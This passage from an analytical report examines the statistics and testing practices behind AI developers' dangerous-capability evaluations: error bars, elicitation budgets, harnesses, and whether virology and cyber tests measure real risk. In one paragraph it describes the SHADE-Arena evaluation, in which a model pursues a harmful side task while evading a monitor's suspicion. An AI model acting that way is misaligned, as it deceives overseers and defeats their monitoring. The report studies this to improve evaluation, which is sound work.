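| 0.5 | about 79 | 2.8 | −2.4 to +8.4 |
| 0.7 | about 47 | 2.1 | −1.2 to +7.2 |

Every interval includes zero. The lead would stand out from chance only if the correlation were about 0.85 or higher, with the models differing on at most about 25 of the 322 questions. Two models from the same company might well be that similar. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how many questions only Opus 5 got right and how many only Mythos 5 got right, without revealing anything about viruses to an attacker.

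Other differences on the same test hold up despite the statistical uncertainty. Opus 5 leads the older Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points, and even the unpaired interval runs from about 4 to 20 points. Human experts averaged 0.221, 37 points below Opus 5. That average is also uncertain, because SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, notes that experts often answer only some of the questions in its evaluations, but no plausible error would close the gap.

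Anthropic reports the highest score among several versions of the model. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance, and the ordinary formula does not account for this.

The test is also too small to support the opposite conclusion, that the models are equally capable. With correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, detecting a real gap of 3 points 80% of the time would take between 1,300 and 3,000 questions. With 322 questions, the test would reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 to 9 points. If a new model were really 5 points better, a paired test at a correlation of 0.5 would miss the difference more often than not. Missing a real difference is the more worrying error in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because "no significant difference" sounds reassuring even when the test had little chance of finding one.

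### A score just above the line

Anthropic's report also includes two long virology tasks, in which the model has to work through how to design and acquire a virus. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one and 0.872 on the other.

The text gives the 0.802 without a standard error or number of attempts, but almost no test could distinguish it from 0.80. If separate attempts at the task typically differed from their average by only 0.1, a 95% interval that excludes 0.80 would require nearly 10,000 attempts. If each attempt were scored as pass or fail, it would require about 150,000. A score of 0.798 would have meant the same thing, but read literally, it would have fallen below the 0.80 threshold.

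Anthropic counted 0.802 as reaching the threshold, which is the cautious reading. A rule set in advance would be better than case-by-case judgment. For instance, a developer could count a model as having reached the threshold if any part of its interval lies above it. A less precise test would then make that result more likely, which would give the developer a reason to run more attempts. Developers usually compare a single score with the threshold, so a noisy test can help them, because a capable model may score below it by chance.

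### From 2023 to 2026

Miller complained about missing error bars in the literature in general but did not count the intervals in the five reports of 2023, so any comparison starts from an approximate baseline. Miller credited Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, with popularizing confidence intervals.

Anthropic's report on Opus 5 has many more statistics than Miller's complaint would lead one to expect, but its practice changes from one chapter to the next:

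| Evaluation | Uncertainty in text, table or caption | Labelled? | Amount of testing stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of general capability | 95% interval | yes | 40 benchmarks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | none | – | no |
| Exploits for the Firefox browser | none | – | 250 attempts |
| Single harmful requests | ± value | no | no total |
| Conversations about elections | ± value | no | 120 conversations |
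| Misuse of the coding agent | none | – | 1,220 attempts |
| Simulated audits of behaviour | 95% interval | yes | about 3,200 sessions |
| Honesty under pressure | 95% interval | yes | 904 prompts |

Reporting the number of attempts is useful even without a confidence interval, because readers can calculate one themselves. Opus 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8 and 221 for Mythos 5. The 250 attempts cover 50 types of crash, with five attempts each. Even if each type counted as a single observation, Opus 5's margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, far too small to cast doubt on its rank between the other two. On another cybersecurity test, Opus 5 solved 33.7% and Opus 4.8 solved 24.4%, but readers can't tell whether that gap is meaningful because there were only nine challenges and the text does not give the number of attempts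 per model.

Readers can partly work out what the unlabelled ± values mean. In the election test, a simulated user tries to draw the model into a harmful task. Anthropic ran each of 12 scenarios ten times, and Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of conversations on the consumer app, "± 5%". The simple formula with 120 conversations gives a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% margin of 5.1, so the ± value appears to be a 95% margin. It also appears to treat the conversations as independent, although they come from only 12 scenarios. If the model tends to fail in the same scenarios every time, a clustered interval, as in Miller's second recommendation, would be considerably wider.

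Some labelled intervals seem to account for chance variation between attempts but not for the choice of tasks. In the SHADE-Arena test, the model has to finish an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. Anthropic calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the score many times from random resamples of the results. It resampled the attempts, but apparently not the tasks, and gave each of the 24 tasks equal weight. Anthropic notes that the successes were concentrated in a small number of tasks, so a different set of 24 might have given a rather different success rate.

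The capability index has a different problem, which is that its intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic obtained them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time from a random 80% of the benchmarks. Keeping whole benchmarks together is sensible, since questions from one benchmark are related, but random subsets of that size overlap heavily. For a simple average, the spread of such recalculations is only half the standard error, so the tester has to double it to get a proper interval. Anthropic's description of the chart mentions no such adjustment. If there was none, the intervals of 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 are probably too narrow. Wider intervals would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion that the two models are "statistically indistinguishable" on the index.

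That conclusion is one of the few places where Anthropic considers whether a difference could be due to chance. In another, the success rate of attacks on a computer-using agent rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. The rise came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic dismissed it as noise. Elsewhere Anthropic prints the best score in bold and notes that the bolding ignores the margin of error. Miller had criticised this use of bold. Even with the note, readers have to work out for themselves which of the leads exceed the margin of error.

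### What other developers' charts show

The evidence on other developers comes mainly from their charts. Arawjo (2026) argues in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that error bars have become more common but often mislead. Arawjo, who teaches computer science at the Université de Montréal and maintains software for such statistics, found that most of these bars show one standard error either way. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost always does.

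Readers often compare two scores by checking whether their error bars overlap. If bars of one standard error each just touch, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about 16% of comparisons between equally good models, compared with about 0.6% if the bars are 95% confidence intervals. Touching bars can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a difference, depending on the type of bar, which is often unlabeled.

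Arawjo's examples come from several organisations:

- Google DeepMind gave accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a system that solves mathematical problems.
- Scale AI, a company that runs public leaderboards, printed ± values without a label and called them only a "range" on the full leaderboard.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, labelled its bars as standard errors in just two views of an interactive chart.
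- Anthropic wrote that it had computed error bars "by bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed a standard error or an interval.

The wording of the last example suggests that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, those error bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from which problems happened to be in the test.

The only 95% intervals Arawjo had come across were in a chart by METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. That observation fits the charts that reach a researcher's social media feed better than full model reports. Anthropic's report on Opus 5 includes labelled 95% intervals in several places, and Reed and colleagues found confidence intervals for the virology test in Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Statistical tests are also uncommon in academic work,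 since Arawjo cites a survey of 445 benchmark papers in which only 16% used any.

Arawjo wants developers to use labelled 95% intervals by default, preferably drawn as bars that fade out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits. He also cautions that the simple formula works badly with fewer than about 30 observations. Anthropic, for example, gave each model eight attempts at an RNA design task and plotted the attempts as separate points. Separate points are more informative than an error bar for so few attempts, but Anthropic did not plot attempts that scored below the median human.

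Three of the five developers have published intervals: Meta in 2024, Google DeepMind in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026. These critiques contain no comparable evidence about OpenAI or xAI, and one interval in an older report does not show whether Meta or Google DeepMind still publishes them. Miller worked at Anthropic and the company promoted the paper, so Anthropic is the developer most likely to follow Miller's advice, and its report probably makes the industry look better than it is.

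### Is sampling error the wrong worry?

One objection to error bars is that chance is a minor source of error. Prompt formatting and faulty answer keys can also change a score, and a test may not measure what its name suggests. Error bars account for none of these problems, and a narrow one may even do harm by making a bad measurement look precise.

Anthropic's report gives a score of 96.34% for single harmful requests, with a margin of error of only 0.16 points. But a note with the same table warns that older models' scores differ from those in previous reports because of routine changes to the test, which the margin doesn't cover. In ExploitGym, a test of software exploits, the model that writes an exploit also judges whether it used the intended flaw. If the model judges its own work leniently, running more attempts will narrow the margin without correcting the score.

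Chance has a larger effect on scores from small tests, though. The 95% margin of error on a 322-question virology test is over 5 points, about the same as the formatting effect that Anthropic once reported. Many dangerous-capability evaluations have far fewer questions, because expert questions are expensive to write and long tasks are expensive to run.

The objection also has less force for comparisons between models. If an answer key has ten mistakes, both models lose marks for giving the right answer, and much of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Sampling error cancels only to the extent that the two models' marks correlate. When a developer has tested a new model and its predecessor in the same way and claims that the new one is no more dangerous, sampling error may well be the main thing that could make the claim wrong. Systematic error does not cancel when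 a score is compared with a fixed threshold such as 0.80, because it shifts the score but not the threshold.

Error bars are also easy to calculate. A standard error takes a few lines of code and data the developer already has, while finding a systematic error may take months of work with experts. The standard error is a minimum estimate of a score's uncertainty, because it doesn't include systematic error.

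### Verdicts on the three recommendations

Developers have partly adopted the practice of reporting error bars with the number of questions and runs. Anthropic gives error bars for several evaluations but not all, and often doesn't label them. Other developers' charts now include error bars more often than before, usually showing one standard error. Arawjo's examples give little reason to expect full adoption.

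Allowance for related questions barely qualifies as partly adopted. Anthropic keeps whole benchmarks together when it estimates uncertainty in its capability index, but apparently does not do the same for the ten conversations per scenario in the election test.

On present evidence, the recommendation to report the uncertainty of a difference between models, and to use a test large enough to detect that difference, remains rhetorical. In 2024 Anthropic recommended that any report comparing two models publish the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the models' scores. Anthropic's 2026 report compares models on nearly every page of its chapters on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but gives none of these figures in the text or captions of those chapters. It also doesn't state there how large a difference its tests could have detected. One report from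 another developer with an interval for a difference would raise this verdict from rhetorical to partly adopted.

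## Disclosure of how models were tested

An error bar shows how much a score could vary by chance when a test is run in one particular way. With a different prompt or a larger budget, the same model can score far outside that range. Readers who don't know how a developer ran a test can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a half-hearted attempt to test it.

### What moves a score

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 shows roughly how large these effects are, because it often gives results for the same model under several conditions.

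Tools can greatly change a model's score. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Opus 5 scored 29.6% without tools and 83.0% when it could crop the image and run code. On BenchCAD, where a model writes code that recreates a mechanical part from pictures of it, Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 without tools (0.366 to 0.378) but well above it with tools (0.821 to 0.678). Comparing models on this task therefore makes little sense without specifying the tools.

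Scores also depend on how much effort the model is set to use. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks for an agent at a command line, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high effort and 44.4% at the setting above that. But on the coding test FrontierCode, its scores fell at the highest settings because it started to improve code it had not been asked to change. A brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. Anthropic still published the scores obtained without that instruction, in keeping with the official version of the test.

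Models sometimes lose points for purely clerical reasons. An earlier set-up for a test of research reports required models to mark where the finished report began and ended. At high effort, they occasionally omitted the markers, and the grading software treated a complete report as empty.

Safeguards also lower scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.7% on FrontierBench, but its safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests) intervened in 26% of attempts and passed work to the older Opus 4.8, which scored 18.7% on the same test. The classifiers intervened in only 4% of Opus 5's attempts, so some of its lead over Fable 5 may come from lighter safeguards.

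The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate for a single task. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. The relevant figure depends on the danger. A hacker can see immediately whether an exploit works and keep trying until one does. An amateur following instructions for growing a virus may not find out for weeks that a step was wrong, so the single-attempt success rate is more informative in that case.

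The formula doesn't work on an average over many tasks. A model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others will average 10% however often it tries. To work out the score for ten attempts, a reader needs the results for each task.

### Weak tests and unequal tests

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 50% or more on some test. The model would score 80% with good tools, but the testers give it none and measure 30%. The figure is accurate, and the developer concludes that the model is safe. Users then add the tools themselves. If the report had listed the test conditions, an outsider might have noticed that the tools were missing.

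Developers have a marketing incentive to elicit their own models' abilities more fully than their rivals'. They rarely need to do this deliberately, because they often copy rivals' scores from elsewhere. On ArxivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions, Opus 5 scored 90.8% in Anthropic's test, while the 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a public leaderboard. Anthropic notes that its set-up also gave Opus 4.8 a higher score than the leaderboard did, so part of Opus 5's 4-point lead may come from the set-up.

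Anthropic took more care on FrontierBench, where it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same software as its own models and measured 37.5%. On OfficeQA, a test of searching old Treasury documents, unequal conditions put Opus 5, the new model, at a disadvantage because it had its production safeguards switched on and the older Claude models did not. Readers can account for the difference in all three cases because Anthropic describes it.

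A developer can describe a test fully without running it well. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheets, which call the result a lower-bound estimate, Meta ran its sensitive biology tests for Muse Spark on isolated computers without external tools. The elicitation was weak, but it was openly described and had an obvious security reason.

### Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU

When Google introduced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, its headline claim was that Gemini Ultra had become the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google's technical report put the experts at 89.8% and gave two scores for each model:

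| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt, then one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts, combined by software | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points under the usual method at the time, which gave the model five solved examples. The headline score came from a method that Google proposed in the same report. The model generates 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If enough of the answers agree, the majority answer counts. Otherwise, the software discards all 32 and uses an answer the model generates without sampling. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using questions that were not in the test.

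An appendix shows where the gain came from. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with a single answer, 85.0% with a majority vote among 32 answers, and 90.0% when the software could discard the vote. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the majority vote, but did not improve further when the software could discard it.

Google disclosed its testing well. It applied the new method to both models, printed both pairs of scores and explained the procedure. Its choice of headline figure was less fair, because few people ask a chatbot the same question 32 times. The figure is better evidence of what users could get from Gemini Ultra with some effort than of which product was better.

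### A virology test in two formats

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 listed a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the older o1's. Readers could easily conclude that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks the single correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a harder format in which the model has to identify every correct statement. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which would hide a better model's advantage.

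The format is part of the test itself, so giving o3 more time or better tools would not necessarily have revealed the difference. The easier format made both models look more capable and may have hidden an increase in capability from one to the next. It also made comparisons with human experts misleading, because the experts had taken the harder version.

Chance may explain some of the discrepancy. If both formats had 322 questions and the errors were unrelated, the 9-point gap in the harder format has a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 16.5 points, and the tie in the easier format is compatible with a true gap of up to 7.6 points either way. These ranges overlap, and a discrepancy this large between formats would arise by chance about one time in ten. OpenAI's early version also had slightly different questions.

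SecureBio's recommendation appeared after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. OpenAI did state the format, but Reed and colleagues also wanted it to explain what the choice of format meant for the result, as it had done in the same report for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes instructions to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the history the model sees at each step. Controlling the history matters on long tasks because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

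In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with results on its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation released two scores for Astra on the same day: 62.7% on its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

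Anthropic reports 30.2% for Opus 5. Astra therefore leads by about 32 points on the Standard figure, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like one, and by about 70 points on the other. Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points, more than its lead over Opus 5 on the Standard figure.

People choosing between models need the 62.7% score, unless rival models are also tested with harnesses designed by their makers. The 99.9% score is useful for judging how far the technology can go, and it would be the one to compare with a threshold if ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous capability. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), says that the model “saturates ARC-AGI-3”. That is a fair description of the model together with OpenAI's software, but readers can't tell that the claim includes the software unless the harness is named.

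### Budgets and best scores for Claude Opus 5

None of the spring 2025 reports gave the full account of elicitation that STREAM recommends. Anthropic now comes much closer for some of its tests. In the RNA design task, a model uses measurements of RNA sequences to design better ones. Anthropic reports that each model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool time, a million tokens, a graphics processor and standard scientific software. The human participants were told to spend no more than two or three hours, so the time limits are comparable.

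Anthropic also ran the task with a much larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens, and let the model read eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, along with their scores. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 under the shorter limits but fell slightly behind on all but one measure under the longer ones. Reporting only the short test would have given a different impression of which model was more capable.

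For a task on predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions, with 24 hours, two million tokens and no internet access. Anthropic explains the older virology tests in much less detail and refers readers to previous reports.

The cybersecurity tests show that the right amount of effort to put into a test depends on its purpose. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic gave each model 300 turns and five attempts per vulnerability, and raised the time limit from 5 to 12 hours so that slow thinking would not end an attempt early. In one variant, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it gave up before the limit, which raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of 16 steps. But Anthropic used no scaffold designed to raise scores,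 which makes the results easier to compare with other people's, though probably lower than a determined attacker could achieve.

Even a generous token limit can constrain a model's performance in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt in simulated attacks on computer networks, fifty times the highest limit in Anthropic's biology tests. The institute still thought higher limits would probably improve performance.

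Anthropic's card is somewhat confusing about safeguards. Its introduction says that tests include safeguards unless otherwise specified, but the ExploitBench section describes production safeguards as disabled “as elsewhere in this card”. These statements can both be true if one refers to the model's own refusal training and the other to the classifiers around it. When a test's description specifies neither, readers can't tell which safeguards were active.

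For biology, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions saved at different points in training, as well as a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate a capability ceiling. Testing the helpful-only version prevents refusals from concealing what the model can do, and if one snapshot performs badly, another may still show the capability. The method is also cautious, because the published scores, taken together, may be better than any single version could achieve.

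Taking the best score from several snapshots is a poor way to compare models. Suppose that five snapshots are equally good at the 322-question virology test. Since they answer the same questions, their scores differ only because of randomness in their answers. If the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, as in Miller's example, this randomness gives each score a standard error of about 2.2 points. The best of the five scores would then be, on average, 2.6 points above the true level, which is close to Opus 5's 3-point lead over Mythos 5 on that test. The bias largely cancels if both models had the same number of snapshots, but Anthropic says only that Opus 5 had “multiple”.

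Testing several versions doesn't help if they all share a flaw that better prompting would fix. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger in biology partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed in both runs because it got stuck checking its own work. On FrontierCode, a brief instruction had largely corrected a similar tendency to do too much. In its account of the protein experiment, Anthropic doesn't mention trying such an instruction, so the result may partly reflect a fixable prompting problem.

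### The charge of under-elicitation

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, whose two websites on AI companies' safety work the Future of Life Institute credits as inspirations, accused the leading developers of routinely underestimating their models' capabilities. He argued that companies withheld tools from the models, allowed too few attempts or left trivial failures uncorrected, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. He conceded that he had cherry-picked his examples, because too little information was public for a systematic analysis.

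The examples are striking all the same:

| Developer and test | Developer's first score | Score under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, part of RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.51 for the same model, tested by METR |
| Google DeepMind, AI research tasks | about 0.15 | about 0.72, after Google DeepMind counted several attempts |
| Meta, one cybersecurity test | 5% | 100%, after other researchers added tools and step-by-step reasoning |

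These problems differ in kind. Meta's is the clearest case of weak elicitation. The company concluded from its low scores that language models were unlikely to change cyberattacks much, but its tests had denied the models help that any competent user would provide. Google DeepMind changed how it counted attempts, which affects the interpretation of the results more than the model's behaviour. The cause of Anthropic's gap is unclear, but the gap is large compared with the improvement between models. Anthropic's next model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own test, only 0.03 above its predecessor, whereas METR had gained 0.30 with the older model.

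The companies come closest to replying in their own documents. Anthropic wrote that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure, which it aimed to reduce. That explains little, since poor infrastructure can be a form of poor elicitation. Google DeepMind in effect conceded the point about attempts with its recalculation. In a later edition of its tests, Meta called the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning a limitation but used the same method again.

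By 2026 some of the practices he criticised had changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta tested Muse Spark with an agent that could run commands and install software, and reported results for 1 to 30 attempts on one set of hacking challenges. Google DeepMind ran RE-Bench with a scaffold from METR, almost unchanged. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts, but allowed only one attempt on a set of difficult research problems from its own work.

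Google DeepMind left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they need internet access. For its tests of AI research and misalignment, it used Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends more computing time on a problem. It tried both modes in the cybersecurity tests, and Deep Think did significantly worse than the ordinary mode. A developer that tests only the mode that uses the most computing time may therefore miss the model's best performance.

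The safety index's elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods, so it can't show whether elicitation is now good enough. The indicator also has no grade of its own. Yet the index's summary praises Anthropic for “strong elicitation”, which is a claim about quality. To test such a claim, an outsider would have to take the same model and try to get a higher score, as METR did.

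### From 2023 to 2026

The 2023 reports described some test conditions. For Claude 2, Anthropic stated how many solved examples each prompt contained. Meta's report on Llama 2 gave the temperatures for its coding tests. Google's MMLU appendix is more detailed than many accounts from 2026.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 disclosed the most about tests for dangerous capabilities. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI described the simple loop that let the model run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It also disclosed that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts. Readers in 2023 could therefore see that the test might have missed some capabilities.

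For 2026, the Future of Life Institute's sheets allow a rough comparison with Anthropic's latest report. They cover GPT-5.5 rather than Astra, and some of the details for Gemini come from the report on Gemini 3 Pro. A dash means that the sheets give no specifics:

| Model | Version tested | Versions without safeguards | Tools and scaffold | Attempts and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Final version by default; several snapshots for biology | Helpful-only for biology; classifiers off for cyber | Graphics processor, scientific software | 5 to 8 attempts; time, token or turn limits for many tests |
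| GPT-5.5 | Same as released | Version with fewer refusals | Linux machine with hacking tools | Up to 12 attempts, from 16 runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changed after final tests; changes described | Safety filters off for outside testers | Custom controller, command line, Python | – |
| Muse Spark | Same as released | Helpful-only for biology, chemistry and social engineering | Agent with command line and Python | 1 to 30 attempts; up to 100 guesses per challenge |
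| Grok 4.1 | – | Yes, for dual-use tests | – | – |

A developer's report may contain information that is marked here with a dash, since the institute's staff were summarising long documents. The filled cells still show a clear change. Developers now commonly describe agents, tools and model versions without refusals, both for tests of severe dangers and for academic benchmarks.

Some of this increase in detail was inevitable because there is now more to describe. In 2023 a model usually answered a question in one go, so the prompt and temperature described most of the test. Nobody can test a model that works for 24 hours without first setting a time limit and giving it tools.

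### Reasons for withholding details

The strongest reason to withhold details of how a model was tested is misuse. A prompt or scaffold that gets a model to produce working exploits is useful to an attacker, and the same may apply to instructions for planning work on viruses. But knowing the number of attempts, the token limit and whether the model had a web browser would help an attacker very little, and outsiders need those details most to judge whether the testers tried hard enough. For anything more sensitive, developers can use STREAM's exemption for details that an independent body has seen.

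Contamination is a reason to keep test questions private, but hardly a reason to withhold the budgets and tools used in testing. Learning a test's token limit would not bring a future model closer to knowing the answers.

Trade secrets are harder to assess from outside. A good scaffold takes work to build and may be part of a product. Anthropic cites competition as its reason for publishing only limited data on how much AI speeds up its own research. But the same report describes its multi-agent scaffolds at length, including the tools agents use to message each other. With a team of ten agents, Opus 5 scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, which was 3.1 points above its best result alone. If a company can publish such details when they show its product at its best, commercial secrecy is a weak argument for omitting similar details about a test for danger.

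### Verdicts on elicitation

The recommendation to identify the model version and the active safeguards narrowly qualifies as adopted. Anthropic and Meta identify both for most of their dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI identified both for GPT-5.5, but if its documents for Astra were less explicit, the verdict would drop to partly adopted.

Developers have partly adopted the recommendation to describe prompts, tools, budgets and attempts in enough detail for an outsider to judge the testing. Anthropic comes close to doing this for the RNA task, but not for the older virology tests. The other developers describe tools more often than limits, and xAI's card appears to contain little about either.

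Developers have also partly adopted the practice of reporting results under more than one set of conditions. Anthropic varies tools, effort and budgets in many tests, Meta varies the number of attempts, and Google DeepMind has compared two modes of the same model. Google already reported MMLU results this way in 2023, before any of the calls.

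## Reasons given for what a test measures

A score is useful only if doing well on the test is related to the danger being assessed. A developer can draw out a model's best performance and report it with an error bar, but still have measured the wrong thing.

### From a threat to a score

The argument behind a dangerous-capability evaluation connects a threat, an ability that the threat requires, tasks that stand for that ability, and a score on those tasks. One threat that Anthropic considers is that a model could greatly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known biological weapon. Such people would need to work out why an experiment had failed. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about failed experiments, and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on it. To treat this score as evidence about the threat, a reader has to assume that the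 threat requires this ability, that the questions test it, and that the score accurately reflects how well the model answers them, and any of these assumptions could be wrong.

The link between threat and ability does not hold if the real obstacle is something else, such as access to a laboratory. The link between ability and tasks does not hold if the tasks leave out something essential. For example, virologists wrote the test's questions in technical language, but a beginner may not notice that anything has gone wrong or know how to describe it. The link between tasks and score does not hold if a model can earn marks without the ability, or lose them despite having it.

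OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the software flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI also built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better on this version than its predecessor, so memory alone does not explain the improvement.

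Developers can support the links between a test, an ability and a threat in three ways, which differ greatly in strength. They can name the ability the test is meant to measure, such as laboratory troubleshooting. They can explain why the threat requires that ability and why the test's tasks represent it. Or they can check whether scores predict real-world outcomes, such as whether people with access to a high-scoring model do better in a real laboratory.

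A cheaper check compares tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria that go back to a psychology paper from 1955. Tests of the same construct should agree, which is called convergent validity, and tests of different constructs should agree less, which is called discriminant validity. The simplest model of this treats each score as the product of a hidden ability and some error:

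score = λ × ability + error

Here λ is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If scores and abilities all have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, two tests of the same ability have a correlation of λ₁ × λ₂, which is 0.72 for values of 0.9 and 0.8. If the tests measure two abilities with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.36. A virology test that correlated as strongly with a mathematics test as with another virology test would probably be measuring general ability. New models tend to beat old ones on almost everything, so correlations between tests are easy to find, and the second criterion is harder to meet.

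### How 445 benchmark papers justified their tests

Developers take many of their tests from academic papers. Arawjo's figure of 16% for statistical testing comes from a survey of such papers, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The survey started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A language model then screened out those clearly off the subject, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. To be included, a paper had to introduce a new or substantially changed benchmark and report how language models performed on it.

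The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper:

| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

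Most papers said what their test was meant to measure, about half argued that the test measured it, and under a third compared the test with anything closer to real conditions. Nearly half of the definitions concerned ideas whose meaning is disputed, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, a school mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to show how a borrowed test can mislead. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would be a poor guide to how it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

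The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which for a yes-or-no question means they gave the same answer about three times in four. The survey also excludes tests that companies build and publish without peer review, so it cannot show how well developers justify their own tests. But a developer that uses a published benchmark has a roughly even chance of finding an argument for its validity in the original paper, and may have to supply one itself.

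### Biology tests and the danger they stand for

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI reviewed what eight companies had published on biological weapons risk by June 2025. They found nothing on the subject from four of the companies, including xAI. Among the others, automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

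Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of these question sets, because its questions draw on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. They had more doubts about ProtocolQA, in which the model must say how to fix errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. The errors may not resemble real mistakes, and anyone working in a laboratory could look up the correct protocol. A third set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, seemed to them closer to a science quiz.

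They also pointed out that a low score on such tests is reassuring, because someone who lacks textbook knowledge is unlikely to manage the practical work. But a high score is ambiguous, because the practical work may still be too hard. By mid-2025 models had reached or passed expert level on most of the public question sets, so these tests could no longer provide much reassurance.

Other kinds of test might have filled the gap, but the companies described them too briefly. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic measured how much the model improved people's written plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. The level of concern was five times that baseline, or 125%, and Anthropic did not explain whether scores could exceed 100%.

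Sceptics of the threat argue that the main obstacles to building a weapon are physical, such as manual skill and access to equipment. Ho and Berg accepted that the tests barely measured these obstacles, but thought sceptics might overrate manual skill, which virologists do not single out as the main difficulty. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs build weapons. They still found Anthropic's decision to add safeguards for Claude Opus 4 largely justified, because the tests could not rule out the danger either.

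### A trial in a real laboratory

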